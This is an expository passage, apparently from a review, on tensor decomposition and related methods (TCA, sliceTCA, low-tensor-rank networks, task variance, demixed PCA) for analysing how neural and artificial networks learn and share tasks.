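Williams and colleagues tried the method on an artificial recurrent network, where they could compare the method's output with the network's weights. The network had 50 neurons and learned, over 750 training trials, to report whether a noisy input was positive or negative on average. Its weights changed from trial to trial, so the trial factor serves as the training factor.

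One component was enough to describe the activity. It could cover both answers because its trial factor can be positive on some trials and negative on others. More surprisingly, it also covered both the beginning and the end of training, because the neurons started with small preferences for one answer or the other and learning amplified them. If learning had assigned neurons to the two answers afresh, the early and late patterns would have differed, and the fit would have needed at least one component for each.

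The team then compared the neuron factor with the network's 50-by-50 matrix of recurrent connections. An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of activity that the connections feed back scaled but otherwise unchanged. The neuron factor closely matched the leading eigenvector, the one with the largest scaling. TCA used only the activations, so the match with the weights is fairly independent evidence that the component reflects how the network sustains its decision and is not an accident of the fit. The match is still a correlation between two descriptions of the network, and a 50-neuron network that makes a single binary decision is about the easiest case for the method.

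### Parameter counts in a larger recording

The team's recording from the prefrontal cortex of mice navigating a maze is a harder test. It covers 282 neurons, 111 time points and 600 trials, or 18,781,200 numbers. A TCA model with 15 components needs one weight per neuron, time point and trial in each component:

$$15 \times (282 + 111 + 600) = 14{,}895.$$

To apply PCA without averaging over trials, we have to unfold the array into 282 rows and 111 × 600 = 66,600 columns. Fifteen components then need

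$$15 \times (282 + 66{,}600) = 1{,}003{,}230$$

weights, about 67 times as many. Averaging over the trials first brings PCA down to 15 × (282 + 111) = 5,895, but discards everything that changed from one trial to the next, including learning.

With the same number of components, a table factorisation always fits the unfolded array at least as well as TCA does, because every TCA component is also a valid table component. The difference in error between the two shows how much error TCA's assumption adds. If the difference is small, the patterns keep their shape and mostly vary in strength. If it is large, the time courses or the groups of units probably change over training, and TCA's factors will be misleading.

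TCA received no information about what the mouse was doing on each trial. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of methods for neural populations, recommends TCA for exploratory work for this reason, since an experimenter can compare the trial factors with behaviour or learning afterwards. The comparison is fairer because behavioural labels did not shape the components. But with 15 trial factors and many behavioural variables, it is easy to find a match by chance, so any match is worth checking on trials that weren't used to find it.

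*Dynamic organization of cerebellar climbing fiber response and synchrony* comes closer to the question of tasks and training. It applies TCA to 6,445 response profiles from the cerebellums of mice learning to respond to one cue and not another. The profiles cover four combinations of cue and response at three stages of learning. Four components accounted for about half the variance. One peaked 200 milliseconds after the cue, appeared mostly when the mouse responded correctly, and strengthened with learning. Another peaked at 100 milliseconds and appeared mostly when the mouse responded to the wrong cue. The components had factors for time, condition and neuron but not for learning, so the researchers followed learning by comparing neuron weights between stages. The same layout would suit separate training runs whose neurons can't be matched. The fit alone can't show whether the unexplained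 variance is noise or structure that the four components missed.

### Adding behaviour to the factorisation

Goulart, Ahn and colleagues (2026) factorise neural activity and behaviour together. In *Transforming Behavioral Neuroscience Discovery with In-Context Learning and AI-Enhanced Tensor Methods*, they study how mice come to fear one place and not another, using one array for neural activity and another for behaviour. Each component has the same trial and time factors in both arrays, plus a neuron factor in the first and a behaviour factor in the second. It also has a separate weight for each array, which shows whether the component contributes to the neural activity, the behaviour or both.

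An equivalent for artificial networks would factorise the activations together with an array of test scores, using the same task and checkpoint factors for both. A component that was large in both arrays would link a group of units to a skill that grew in the same pattern over training. But many things grow during training, so a shared pattern would be weak evidence unless the component was also specific to the task.

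### Choosing the number of components

The experimenter has to choose $R$ before fitting, and too small a value can produce a plausible but wrong component. A one-component fit to the three-unit example has an error of only about 11% of the total sum of squares. Its unit factor is roughly (0.38, 0.82, 0.44), its task factor (0.91, 0.41) and its training factor (0.33, 0.55, 0.77). Anyone who took these factors at face value would conclude that all three units strengthened together on both tasks, although unit 3 never changed and no unit changed on task B.

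Finding the smallest number of components that reproduces an array exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. For a noisy recording, that number is of no practical interest anyway. Researchers therefore use rules of thumb to choose the number of components. Goulart and colleagues complain that the 2018 work on TCA did not clearly identify a reliable method.

The simplest way to choose the number of components, $R$, is to fit models with one component, two components and so on, and plot the error. In the example, the error falls from 11% with one component to zero with two, so the choice is obvious. In real recordings the curve usually flattens gradually, so choosing $R$ takes judgement. Each model has to be fitted separately because TCA components, unlike PCA components, can change when more are added. A component that keeps roughly the same factors at $R$ =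 5, 6 and 7 is more trustworthy than one that appears only at $R$ = 6.

Another approach compares fits from different random starts, after excluding those with clearly larger errors, which got stuck at poor solutions. The experimenter matches the components of two fits, for example with the Hungarian algorithm, and measures the cosine between the matched factors in each mode, which is 1 for identical directions. The product of the cosines is a strict score. If the cosine is 0.95 for the unit factors and 0.9 for each of the other two, the product is only 0.77. When $R$ is too large, the surplus components tend to split real patterns or fit noise in ways that vary between starts, so the scores fall. Even perfect agreement shows only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong, as with the one-component fit to the example.

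Current practice relies on many restarts. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity measures in neuroscience, runs non-negative factorisation from 50 random starts. It uses a rule based on explained variance to set the number of components, typically 8 to 17.

The most direct check on overfitting is to hide some entries of the array, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. Alternating least squares can do this by leaving the hidden entries out of each regression. The predictions improve if an extra component captures real structure and get worse if it fits noise. The hidden entries must be scattered, because hiding a whole checkpoint would leave no data for estimating that checkpoint's weights. But activations at neighbouring moments are often very similar, so a single hidden entry may be easy to guess from its neighbours.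 Hiding short blocks of time for some units at some checkpoints makes the test harder.

This test may be less decisive for artificial networks than for brains. Measurement noise in brain recordings limits how many components help, but a network's activations on fixed inputs have no such noise. Extra components may therefore keep improving the predictions by describing real but minor structure, and the number to keep then depends on how much detail the experimenter can use. Splitting the inputs into halves and fitting each separately is a more relevant test, since the unit factors for a learned behaviour should not depend on which examples of it the experimenter chose.

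### How far researchers have used TCA on artificial networks

Neuroscientists took up the method quickly. A talk abstract in the Flatiron Institute's *Flatiron Seminars 2023* (2023) describes it as widely adopted in systems neuroscience since the 2018 paper, though the speaker co-wrote that paper. The method has been used much less on artificial networks, and most of the examples come from researchers who also study brains.

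Ghosh, Habashy and colleagues (2025), in *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction*, trained networks to locate a sound from the difference in timing between the two ears. The neurons in these networks emit brief spikes, as biological neurons do, instead of continuous activations. The team used TCA as a supplementary tool to explore the spiking activity and compare it across several trained networks. Their main account of how the networks solved the task came from a separate analysis, in which a model with six parameters approximated the trained network extremely well. The solution seems to work by subtracting pairs of signals to find the point where they cancel. The team had first suspected that it worked by detecting spikes that arrive together.

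Two related papers, *Manifolds and Modules* (2025) and *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026), apply non-negative factorisation to a network trained to model recordings from brains. Their arrays have one mode for 2,000 units, one for 6 stimuli and one for 296 combinations of time and 8 directions of motion. Each component shows which units share a response over time and which stimuli evoke it. Neither array has a mode for training. *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* (2023) includes training, but stacks the weights of recurrent networks rather than their activations.

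Few studies apply TCA to large language models. One example is *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), which applies CP decomposition to their internal representations to detect attempts to bypass safety training. In Tarasov and colleagues' survey, interpretability is the least developed use of tensor methods apart from tokenisation. Besides work on notation, the survey covers three interpretability methods, which concern a layer's weights, the decoder of a sparse autoencoder and a representation of the whole transformer as a single operator. It lists no study that factorises a language model's activations over training.

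The nearest relative on language models adds effects where TCA multiplies them. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, arrange a layer's hidden states into an array of input texts, positions and dimensions, and write the state for text $c$ at position $t$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

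Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is how the average state at position $t$ differs from it, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the corresponding difference for text $c$, and the residual is what remains. The first three terms are averages or differences of averages, so they need no iterative fitting. Across several models and datasets, the position terms formed a smooth, often spiral curve in a few dimensions, the text terms clustered by topic, and the two sets were nearly at right angles. But this model puts every interaction between position and text into the residual. If a unit responds strongly only at certain positions in certain texts, a TCA component can represent that as one effect, but an additive model can't.

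The scarcity may be partly because positions in different texts don't correspond as time points in laboratory trials do, so the time mode needs the kind of alignment described earlier. The number of components is probably a more serious obstacle. For the array of 512 units, 64 positions and 20 checkpoints in the example above, Kruskal's condition can guarantee uniqueness for at most 82 components. That is plenty for the broad patterns in how a network learns a few tasks, but researchers who build sparse dictionaries expect a single layer of a language model to represent far more features than it has neurons. Most of those features are active on only a few inputs, so averaging over prompts would largely erase them before factorisation.

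## When the pattern across units changes during training

TCA lets training strengthen or weaken a component but not change its units, and networks need not learn this way. Suppose that a feature sits on unit 1 at the first checkpoint, on unit 2 at the second and on unit 3 at the third, and that whichever unit carries it has activations of 1, 2 and 1 at three successive moments:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
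|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 1 |

TCA needs three components for this one feature. Taking only the second moment leaves a table of units by checkpoints with 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Each TCA component adds the same unit pattern, scaled up or down, to every column. Two components can therefore produce only mixtures of two patterns, which cannot give all three columns. The best single component leaves two thirds of the sum of squares unexplained.

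Three components fit perfectly, but the result is misleading. In the simplest solution, each component involves one unit at one checkpoint, which looks like three short-lived features that happen to share a time course. Because all three time factors are the same, the k-ranks sum to 7, below the 8 that Kruskal's condition requires. Other solutions fit just as well, so TCA may return three components that each mix all the units. Requiring non-negative weights rules out those mixtures but still leaves three components.

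### Slice tensor component analysis

Pellegrino and colleagues relax the assumption with slice tensor component analysis (sliceTCA). Each of its components is a list of weights along one mode multiplied by a full table of weights over the other two. With checkpoints in place of trials, the model is

$$x[n,t,k] \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R_{\text{unit}}} w_r[n]\,A_r[t,k] + \sum_{r=1}^{R_{\text{time}}} b_r[t]\,B_r[n,k] + \sum_{r=1}^{R_{\text{check}}} a_r[k]\,C_r[n,t].$$

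The components in the first sum are unit-slicing. Each has a fixed group of units whose shared time course can differ at every checkpoint. The components in the second sum are time-slicing. Each has a fixed time course, but the units that follow it can change from one checkpoint to the next. A checkpoint-slicing component gives every unit its own time course and scales the whole pattern up or down over training, which suits sequences in which units become active one after another. A TCA component is the special case in which the table is the product of two factors.

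The moving feature needs only one time-slicing component. Its time factor $b$ is (1, 2, 1), and its table $B$ has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

This fit doesn't prove that a single feature moved. The table allows any change of units, so three unrelated features with the same time course would also fit into one component. Using inputs instead of moments as the mode gives better evidence, because the fixed list then shows how strongly each input evokes the feature. Crosscoders, the sparse dictionaries covered later, use a similar arrangement.

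### The cost in weights and ambiguity

The tables make sliceTCA components large. For the earlier example of 512 units, 64 positions and 20 checkpoints, one component of each type needs the following number of weights:

| Component | What stays fixed over training | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| TCA | Units and time course | 512 + 64 + 20 = 596 |
| Unit-slicing | Units | 512 + 64 × 20 = 1,792 |
| Time-slicing | Time course | 64 + 512 × 20 = 10,304 |
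| Checkpoint-slicing | Each unit's own time course | 20 + 512 × 64 = 32,788 |

Twenty checkpoint-slicing components could exactly reproduce any recording with 20 checkpoints, because each checkpoint could have its own table. When there are few checkpoints, a good fit with this type of component is therefore weak evidence that the type suits the data.

The extra freedom also brings back ambiguity. Components of the same type can be mixed without changing the fit, just like the patterns in a flat table. Different types can also exchange material. For any list of weights $z$ over the checkpoints,

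$$w[n]A[t,k] + b[t]B[n,k] = w[n]\big(A[t,k]-b[t]z[k]\big) + b[t]\big(B[n,k]+w[n]z[k]\big).$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the left but different tables. If the units $w$ follow the time course $b$ more strongly as training proceeds, that growth can appear in the unit-slicing component, the time-slicing component or partly in each. The fit alone therefore can't show whether a fixed group of units grew stronger or more units came to follow a fixed time course.

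Pellegrino and colleagues choose among the equivalent solutions in three steps. They first minimise the error. Among the solutions that achieve this minimum, they then minimise the summed squares of the three partial reconstructions, one for each component type. Finally, they make the components of each type perpendicular and order them by variance, as PCA does. They prove that, under weak conditions, the result is unique if each step has a unique solution. This makes results reproducible, but the last two steps are conventions, and the network may not be organised that way. The procedure also doesn't work for non-negative sliceTCA.

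### Results on simulated learning and brain recordings

The team's clearest test on learning is a simulation of 80 neurons over 100 trials. The neurons receive a sensory input with a fixed time course, through connections that strengthen for one stimulus and weaken for the other. The rate of change differs between neurons. They also receive a fluctuating signal through connections that never change. SliceTCA recovered the two sources as one time-slicing and one unit-slicing component, while TCA and PCA needed many more components. This result was expected because the simulation was built from exactly these two component types.

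Recordings from animals are less clear-cut. In one, a monkey made 511 straight or curved reaches while electrodes recorded 182 neurons in its motor cortex. The team reconstructed the activity from 12 components and used the reconstruction to predict the hand's velocity. Unit-slicing components gave worse predictions than the raw recording, TCA gave better ones, and trial-slicing components, the counterpart of checkpoint-slicing components, gave the best. Adding a single time-slicing component revealed a signal that peaked about 100 milliseconds before movement and predicted the target's position with an $R^2$ of 0.95 for straight reaches and 0.91 for curved ones. The signal had the same time course on every trial, but the neurons' weights depended on the coming reach, so no single TCA component could have captured it.

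For 286 neurons in the cerebellum and premotor cortex of a mouse, six sliceTCA components (three trial-slicing and three unit-slicing) performed as well as 18 TCA components. The component count makes sliceTCA look more compact than it is, because over 150 moments and 218 trials its six components contain 228,312 weights, about 19 times as many as the 11,772 in the TCA model. Adding time-slicing components made predictions of held-out data worse, so there was no sign in this recording of a fixed time course passing between neurons.

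Time-slicing components mattered far more in a recording of 221 neurons across several regions of another mouse's brain, where they made up 62% of the reconstruction on average. Their weights drifted smoothly over 831 trials. The chosen model had three time-slicing, three unit-slicing and two trial-slicing components, and explained between 33% and 49% of the activity, depending on the region. But none of these recordings followed an animal learning its task from the beginning, and the team only speculates that time-slicing components would capture slow changes due to learning.

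### Constraining the weights instead of the activations

*Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* takes another route. It applies the TCA assumption to a recurrent network's weights and lets the activations change as the weights dictate. Stacking the weight matrices from successive checkpoints gives an array of units by units by checkpoints, in which the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ at checkpoint $k$ is

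$$W^{(k)}_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_r[k]\,p_r[i]\,q_r[j].$$

Component $r$ adds up the units' outputs with weights $q_r$ and feeds the total back to the units in the proportions $p_r$. Its strength at checkpoint $k$ is $c_r[k]$. The activity then follows

$$\tau\,\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + W^{(k)}\phi(x) + B\,u^{(k)}(t),$$

where $x$ holds the units' internal states, $\phi$ turns states into outputs, $u^{(k)}$ is the external input, $B$ holds the input weights and $\tau$ sets the speed. The researchers adjust all the factors by gradient descent until the simulated outputs, passed through a linear readout, match the recorded activity.

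Strengthening a single component can change activity from fading to lasting. For example, in a network of two units with $p = q = (-0.71, 0.71)$, no input and the S-shaped function tanh as $\phi$, any activity dies away while the component's strength $c$ is below 1. At $c = 2$, the units settle at about 1.9 and −1.9, or the reverse, depending on where they start. A smooth increase in $c$ has therefore given the network a memory for a two-way choice. TCA applied to the activations would need extra components to capture this change because the activity's time course is different.

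The units' internal states still lie in the same subspace at every checkpoint, and this subspace has at most $R$ dimensions plus one for each input. So a feature that moved across three units would still need three dimensions.

The model separates inputs from learned weight changes by assumption. The input may depend on the task condition, such as the target of a reach, but not on how far learning has progressed. The strengths $c_r$ may change only smoothly. Any lasting change between early and late trials of the same condition must therefore come from the recurrent weights. Brain recordings require some assumption of this kind, because a suitable external input to unconnected neurons could explain any activity. In an artificial network, researchers can check the assumption, which fails if earlier layers or the input weights also change during training.

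The researchers fitted the model to recordings from macaques learning to reach while a force pushed the hand off course. With five components, the model predicted held-out data about as well as one whose weights could vary freely from trial to trial. But a model with fixed weights explained only about 5% less of the variance than the unrestricted one, so the evidence about learning comes from a small part of the activity.

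An artificial network trained on the same task gives firmer evidence, since its weights are known. Learning to reach changed the weights by a rank-3 matrix, which is a sum of three matrices, each the outer product of a pattern over the receiving units and a pattern over the sending units. Two TCA components could describe the further changes from adapting to the force. The low-tensor-rank model, fitted only to this network's activity, stopped improving at five components, and its weights developed the same rotational dynamics as the network's actual weights. The researchers had to subtract the pre-trained weights before decomposing the weight stack, because the much larger earlier changes would otherwise have hidden the adaptation.

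Few components suffice partly because of how gradient descent works. Each update to a recurrent weight matrix sums, over moments in time, the products of two patterns, the units' outputs and an error signal sent back through the network. If either pattern stays within a few dimensions, so does the update. For a linear network whose initial weights have rank $R_0$, with $m$ inputs and $d$ outputs, the whole stack of weights needs at most $(2R_0+m+d)^2$ components. That is 4 for a network with one input and one output that starts from zero weights. The bound is useless when the initial weights have full rank, as random ones usually do, and it doesn't cover nonlinear networks. For nonlinear networks, the paper derives a bound on the size of each gradient's smaller components, which shrank roughly exponentially in its simulations.

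### Learning which evidence to ignore

In *Using Tensor Decomposition to Understand the Emergence of Recurrent Neural Networks' Dynamics*, a master's thesis from Edinburgh, Müller (2024) applied TCA to the weights of ten networks and also fitted low-tensor-rank networks to their activity. Other researchers had trained the ten networks on a context-dependent decision. The networks received a series of sound pulses, each from the left or right and with a high or low pitch. A cue indicated whether to decide by location or by pitch.

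Saving the recurrent weights of the five 20-unit networks every 1,000 steps gave stacks of 20 × 20 × 120 = 48,000 numbers. Standard methods for choosing the number of components gave values from 1 to 41 for these stacks. Müller mostly used three components, after finding that the main changes appeared at similar steps in models with one to five.

In one network, the weights changed fastest around steps 21,000 and 27,000. At the first change, the network was already choosing the side with more evidence, but it counted location and pitch equally whatever the cue. By the second, it was ignoring whichever feature the cue made irrelevant. The loss began to fall sharply at the first change but showed no distinct drop at the second, so the loss curve alone would not have been enough to detect the second change. Most of the other networks had a single burst of change, perhaps because the two phases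 overlapped or because checkpoints 1,000 steps apart were too far apart to separate them.

The low-tensor-rank model recovered a similar history from that network's activity. A component that tracked the strength of the evidence grew earlier than one that tracked the context. However, the strengths of the model's components also changed in bursts at steps where the TCA of the weights showed none. The model kept the input weights fixed, although the original networks had learned theirs, so changes in the input weights may appear in the model as changes in the recurrent weights. The components were also linked to phases only by their timing, and no intervention tested that link.

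### Telling which assumption holds

In *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles*, Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) developed a test of whether neural activity is simpler across neurons or across conditions, using only repeated PCA-like fits. They recorded neurons over time under many conditions, such as different films or reaches. They unfolded the data array into a matrix with neurons as rows, rebuilt it from a fixed number of patterns and measured the error, then did the same with conditions as rows. The mode (neurons or conditions) with the smaller error is the simpler one.

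At a single moment, the fit across neurons and the fit across conditions have equal errors, because the data form one flat table, which has as many independent rows as independent columns. The team chose enough patterns to leave a 5% error there, then widened the time window and measured which error grew faster. The fit across neurons was 33% better than the fit across conditions in a monkey's visual cortex, but 68% worse in motor cortex. It was better in all three visual recordings and worse in all four motor recordings, while neither fit was clearly better for muscle activity.

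Two linear models offer a possible explanation. If a few external variables drive the neurons, each neuron's response is a mixture of those variables, so the data are simple across neurons. If the neurons instead follow fixed internal dynamics, the starting state determines each condition's activity over time. A mixture of starting states then produces the same mixture of activity, so the data are simple across conditions. Published models of motor cortex showed the same pattern, and only those with strong internal dynamics matched the recordings.

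To study training, an experimenter can replace conditions with checkpoints and compare all three unfoldings, with units, checkpoints or moments as rows. The moving feature needs one pattern with moments as rows, but three with units or checkpoints as rows. The explanation in terms of dynamics doesn't carry over, because the dynamics change between checkpoints. A fair comparison also needs modes of equal length. With 20 checkpoints as rows, 20 patterns always reproduce the data exactly, whatever the network learned, so the experimenter would repeatedly sample 20 units and 20 moments. Seely and colleagues matched their numbers of neurons and conditions for a similar reason.

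A preference for one mode doesn't exclude the others, as the preparatory signal in motor cortex shows. Three simple unfoldings also don't guarantee that TCA will work, because some arrays need only two patterns along each mode but three TCA components. Fitting TCA separately to the early and late checkpoints is a more direct check. If a component keeps the same units, its unit factor should be nearly the same in both fits.

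## Finding the units or subspaces that serve one task

TCA and related methods find the patterns that best reconstruct a recording, and the experimenter then checks whether any of them belongs to a particular task. An experimenter who wants to compare two tasks can instead use the task labels from the start to look for units or subspaces that serve one task but not the other.

### Scoring single units

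The simplest approach is to score each unit by how much its activation varies with a task's inputs. In 2019, a team of neuroscientists introduced a score of this kind called **task variance**. For unit $i$ and task $A$ it is

$$V_A(i) = \Big\langle \big(r_i(j,t) - \langle r_i(j',t)\rangle_{j'}\big)^2 \Big\rangle_{j,t},$$

where $r_i(j,t)$ is the unit's activation at moment $t$ for input $j$, and the angle brackets are averages. In words, we compute the variance over inputs at each moment and then average over moments. A neuron that outputs 0.9 on every input scores zero. So does a unit that only signals which task is under way, because its activation is the same for every input to that task.

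**Fractional task variance** compares two tasks:

$$\mathrm{FTV}(i) = \frac{V_A(i) - V_B(i)}{V_A(i) + V_B(i)}.$$

A unit that varies only in task A scores +1, one that varies only in task B scores −1, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. A unit with a variance of 3 in task A and 1 in task B scores 0.5. Because the score is a ratio, a unit with variances of 0.0001 and 0 also scores +1, although it hardly responds in either task. The team therefore excluded units whose variances totalled less than 0.001 across all tasks.

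Researchers trained one recurrent network of 256 units on 20 tasks, most modelled on tasks that neuroscientists give to animals. The network typically had to report a direction on a circle, such as the direction of a stimulus, the opposite direction, or the direction of the stronger of two stimuli. Grouping the units by their task variances across all 20 tasks gave about 15 clusters. To test a cluster, the researchers set all its units' outgoing weights to zero. One cluster was specialised for the tasks that call for the opposite direction.

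The clearest result came from two tasks in which every stimulus has two modalities, comparable to motion and colour, and the network must ignore one of them. When the units that varied almost only in the first task were ablated, the network could no longer do that task but still did the others. Ablating the units that varied almost only in the second task had the reverse effect. This **double dissociation** is better evidence than either result alone, because a single selective loss might only mean that one task is easier to disrupt. A third group of units varied equally in both tasks, and ablating it harmed every decision task. The clusters therefore corresponded to processing steps, some of which several tasks shared.

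The way a cluster is ablated affects what the result means. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023) uses a narrower ablation that zeroes only the weights from a cluster to the classifiers that read out the answer. The cluster's neurons still influence the rest of the network, so the experiment tests what the classifiers read and gives less evidence about how the network computes it.

Selectivity is a less reliable guide in language models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) ranked units by how strongly they responded to mathematical tasks or to tasks about other people's beliefs. Ablating the lowest-ranked units also affected performance. On all three tests about beliefs, ablating the top 1% of units for mathematics did more damage than ablating the top 1% for beliefs. The damage depends on how much the rest of the network relies on a unit,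 which the ranking doesn't measure.

Clusters don't always form either. The 2019 team trained 256 networks with different settings and found that the activation function had the largest effect on how many clusters formed. Over 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, or a rectified version of it gave two clusters, the fewest the clustering method could return.

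The order of training also affected how units responded. When the team trained the tasks one after another, with a penalty on changing weights that earlier tasks relied on, most units' activity varied about equally in the two tasks that require ignoring a modality. Neurons in the frontal cortex of monkeys doing similar tasks showed the same kind of overlap between tasks.

### Demixed principal component analysis

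Scores for single units ignore patterns across units. PCA finds such patterns, but one component can combine the effects of the task with changes over time. Demixed PCA, which Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) presented in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, splits the activity by cause before reducing it. Averaged over trials, the activation of unit $n$ at moment $t$ in task $a$ is

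$$x[n,t,a] = \mu[n] + \mathrm{time}[n,t] + \mathrm{task}[n,a] + \mathrm{inter}[n,t,a].$$

This is Song and Zhong's additive model with time and task in place of position and text, except that the interaction has its own term instead of going into the residual.

Suppose that a unit has these activations:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 3 |
| Task B | 1 | 7 |

The average is 3. The time part is −2 at moment 1 and +2 at moment 2, and the task part is −1 for task A and +1 for task B. The interaction for task A is +1 at moment 1 and −1 at moment 2, and these signs are reversed for task B. For task B at moment 2, the parts add up to 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. Time accounts for two thirds of the variance, and task and interaction account for a sixth each. The tasks differ only at moment 2, but this one difference is divided between the task part and the interaction. This is a good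 reason to reduce those two parts together.

For each part $X_p$, the method then looks for two matrices that minimise

$$\lVert X_p - F_p D_p X \rVert^2,$$

where $X$ is the full activity with the average removed. The decoder $D_p$ reads a few numbers from the full activity, and the encoder $F_p$ rebuilds part $p$ from them. In PCA, the same directions do both jobs. *Working memory control dynamics follow principles of spatial computing* credits the separate maps with making the method more flexible. For example, the decoder can use directions that ignore changes over time, even if the encoder's directions overlap with them.

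*Neuronal population representation of human emotional memory* compares demixed PCA with PCA and linear discriminant analysis. PCA compresses the data well but mixes causes. Linear discriminant analysis finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, but it distorts the geometry of the data. Demixed PCA is a compromise between the two. Its components for different causes need not be at right angles, as *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* notes, so removing one direction may also remove part of another.

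A unit whose activity depends only on which task is under way has a large task component in demixed PCA but no task variance. If a unit responds to the target's location in one task but not in another, demixed PCA assigns part of its activity to the interaction between task and location. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* uses demixed PCA to separate these effects across three tasks. Neither demixed PCA nor task variance involves intervening on the activity, so each can show only that a unit or direction is informative.

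### How a rotation hides separate tasks

Take two units, $x$ and $y$. In task A, $x$ varies with variance 1 and $y$ stays at zero, and in task B the reverse holds. Their fractional task variances are +1 and −1. Now rotate the activity by 45 degrees, like the arrows in Shi and colleagues' example, so that the recorded units are

$$u = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each new unit has a variance of 0.5 in both tasks, so both units score 0. However, the direction (0.71, 0.71) still recovers $x$, and (−0.71, 0.71) still recovers $y$.

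The scores miss this because each is computed from one unit. In task A, $u$ and $v$ rise and fall together, while in task B one rises as the other falls. This difference appears only in the covariance between the units, which we can use by scoring directions instead of single units. If $C_A$ is the covariance matrix of the activations in task A, a direction $\phi$ has variance $\phi^\top C_A\phi$ in that task. Putting this variance and the corresponding one for task B into the formula for fractional task variance gives +1 for the direction (0.71, 0.71).

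The 2019 team knew about the problem. They compared their scores with those from randomly rotated activity, and suggested other methods for networks without clusters. Their positive results therefore still stand, but an absence of clusters doesn't prove that the tasks are inseparable.

### Steps that several tasks share

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, investigated what the clusters do. They trained recurrent networks on 15 similar tasks and looked for fixed points, the states in which a network would stay if its input never changed. In tasks that require remembering a direction, the fixed points formed a ring, with a different place on it for each direction. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated so that the output weights could read out the stored direction.

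The researchers tested whether two tasks use the same fixed points by changing the network's input from the signal for one task to the signal for the other in 20 small steps and tracking the fixed points. If the points moved smoothly and kept their stability, the researchers counted them as shared. They call such reusable dynamics a **dynamical motif**. For example, one network had to remember a stimulus and respond towards it or away from it, depending on the task. It used different stable points for the two tasks while the stimulus was present, then the same ring of fixed points to remember the response. A sudden jump between fixed points is weaker evidence against sharing than smooth movement is for it, because blending the inputs differently might avoid the jump.

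The ablations fit this account. Driscoll and her co-authors computed the variance separately for each period of each task and clustered the units again. Ablating one cluster harmed performance only on tasks with a delayed response. The ablation barely moved the fixed points of the stimulus period, but the ring no longer turned towards the output. However, the clusters don't match the motifs exactly. The cut-off between clusters is arbitrary, and for two of the six motifs the researchers had to ablate two neighbouring clusters together.

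Networks could also reuse motifs to learn new tasks. One group of networks first learned two separate tasks, responding away from a stimulus and remembering a stimulus. The researchers then trained only the input weights that signal a new task, which required doing both at once. These networks learned the new task about as fast as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never been trained to respond away from a stimulus learned the new task slowly or not at all.

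If parts of a network correspond to steps like these, a search for units that serve exactly one task will fail whenever tasks share steps. The search can also fail because of the activation function. Driscoll and colleagues found that tanh networks treated the same groups of task periods as similar, and concluded that these networks have clusters that don't line up with single units. They suggest that potentially conflicting motifs need orthogonal subspaces, and that using different units is the easiest way to get them when activations can't be negative and training keeps them small. But the ablations described in detail were done on a softplus network, so those ablations don't test the claim about tanh.

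### Searching for separable subspaces

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested that claim. They look for a matrix $Q$ that turns a hidden state $h$ into three blocks of coordinates,

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\mathrm{res}}\,],$$

with one block for each task and a residual for everything else. They compare three families of matrix, each of which includes the one before:

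- A permutation only reorders the units, so it succeeds if different units serve the two tasks.
- An orthogonal map rotates the space, which is enough to undo the 45-degree example.
- An invertible map can also stretch and shear the space, so it can separate directions that are not at right angles. A limit on the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch keeps it from nearly flattening any direction.

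To see what the last family adds, suppose that task A uses the direction (1, 0) and task B uses (0.6, 0.8). No rotation can give each direction its own axis. The matrix

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends the first direction to (1, 0) and the second to (0, 1). If we set the first coordinate to zero and map back with $Q^{-1}$, task A's signal disappears and task B's survives intact. Simply projecting out (1, 0) would leave task B with only (0, 0.8). No invertible map can give five features separate axes in a plane, however, so this method does not solve superposition.

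For the recurrent networks, the researchers train $Q$ together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, to minimise

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{task}}(f_A(z_A), y^A) + \mathcal L_{\mathrm{task}}(f_B(z_B), y^B) + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reg}},$$

where $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the correct outputs and the last term keeps $Q$ within its family. Each block must contain enough information to solve its own task. Neither task term penalises a block for also containing information about the other task, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the tasks will come apart.

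The ablation test takes place in the running network. At every time step, the researchers apply $Q$, set one block to zero, map back and let the network continue. They measure accuracy on 500 held-out trials per task and summarise the results in a **double dissociation index**:

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A^{\mathrm{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\mathrm{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\mathrm{col}}, \Delta_B^{\mathrm{col}}),\; 0\big).$$

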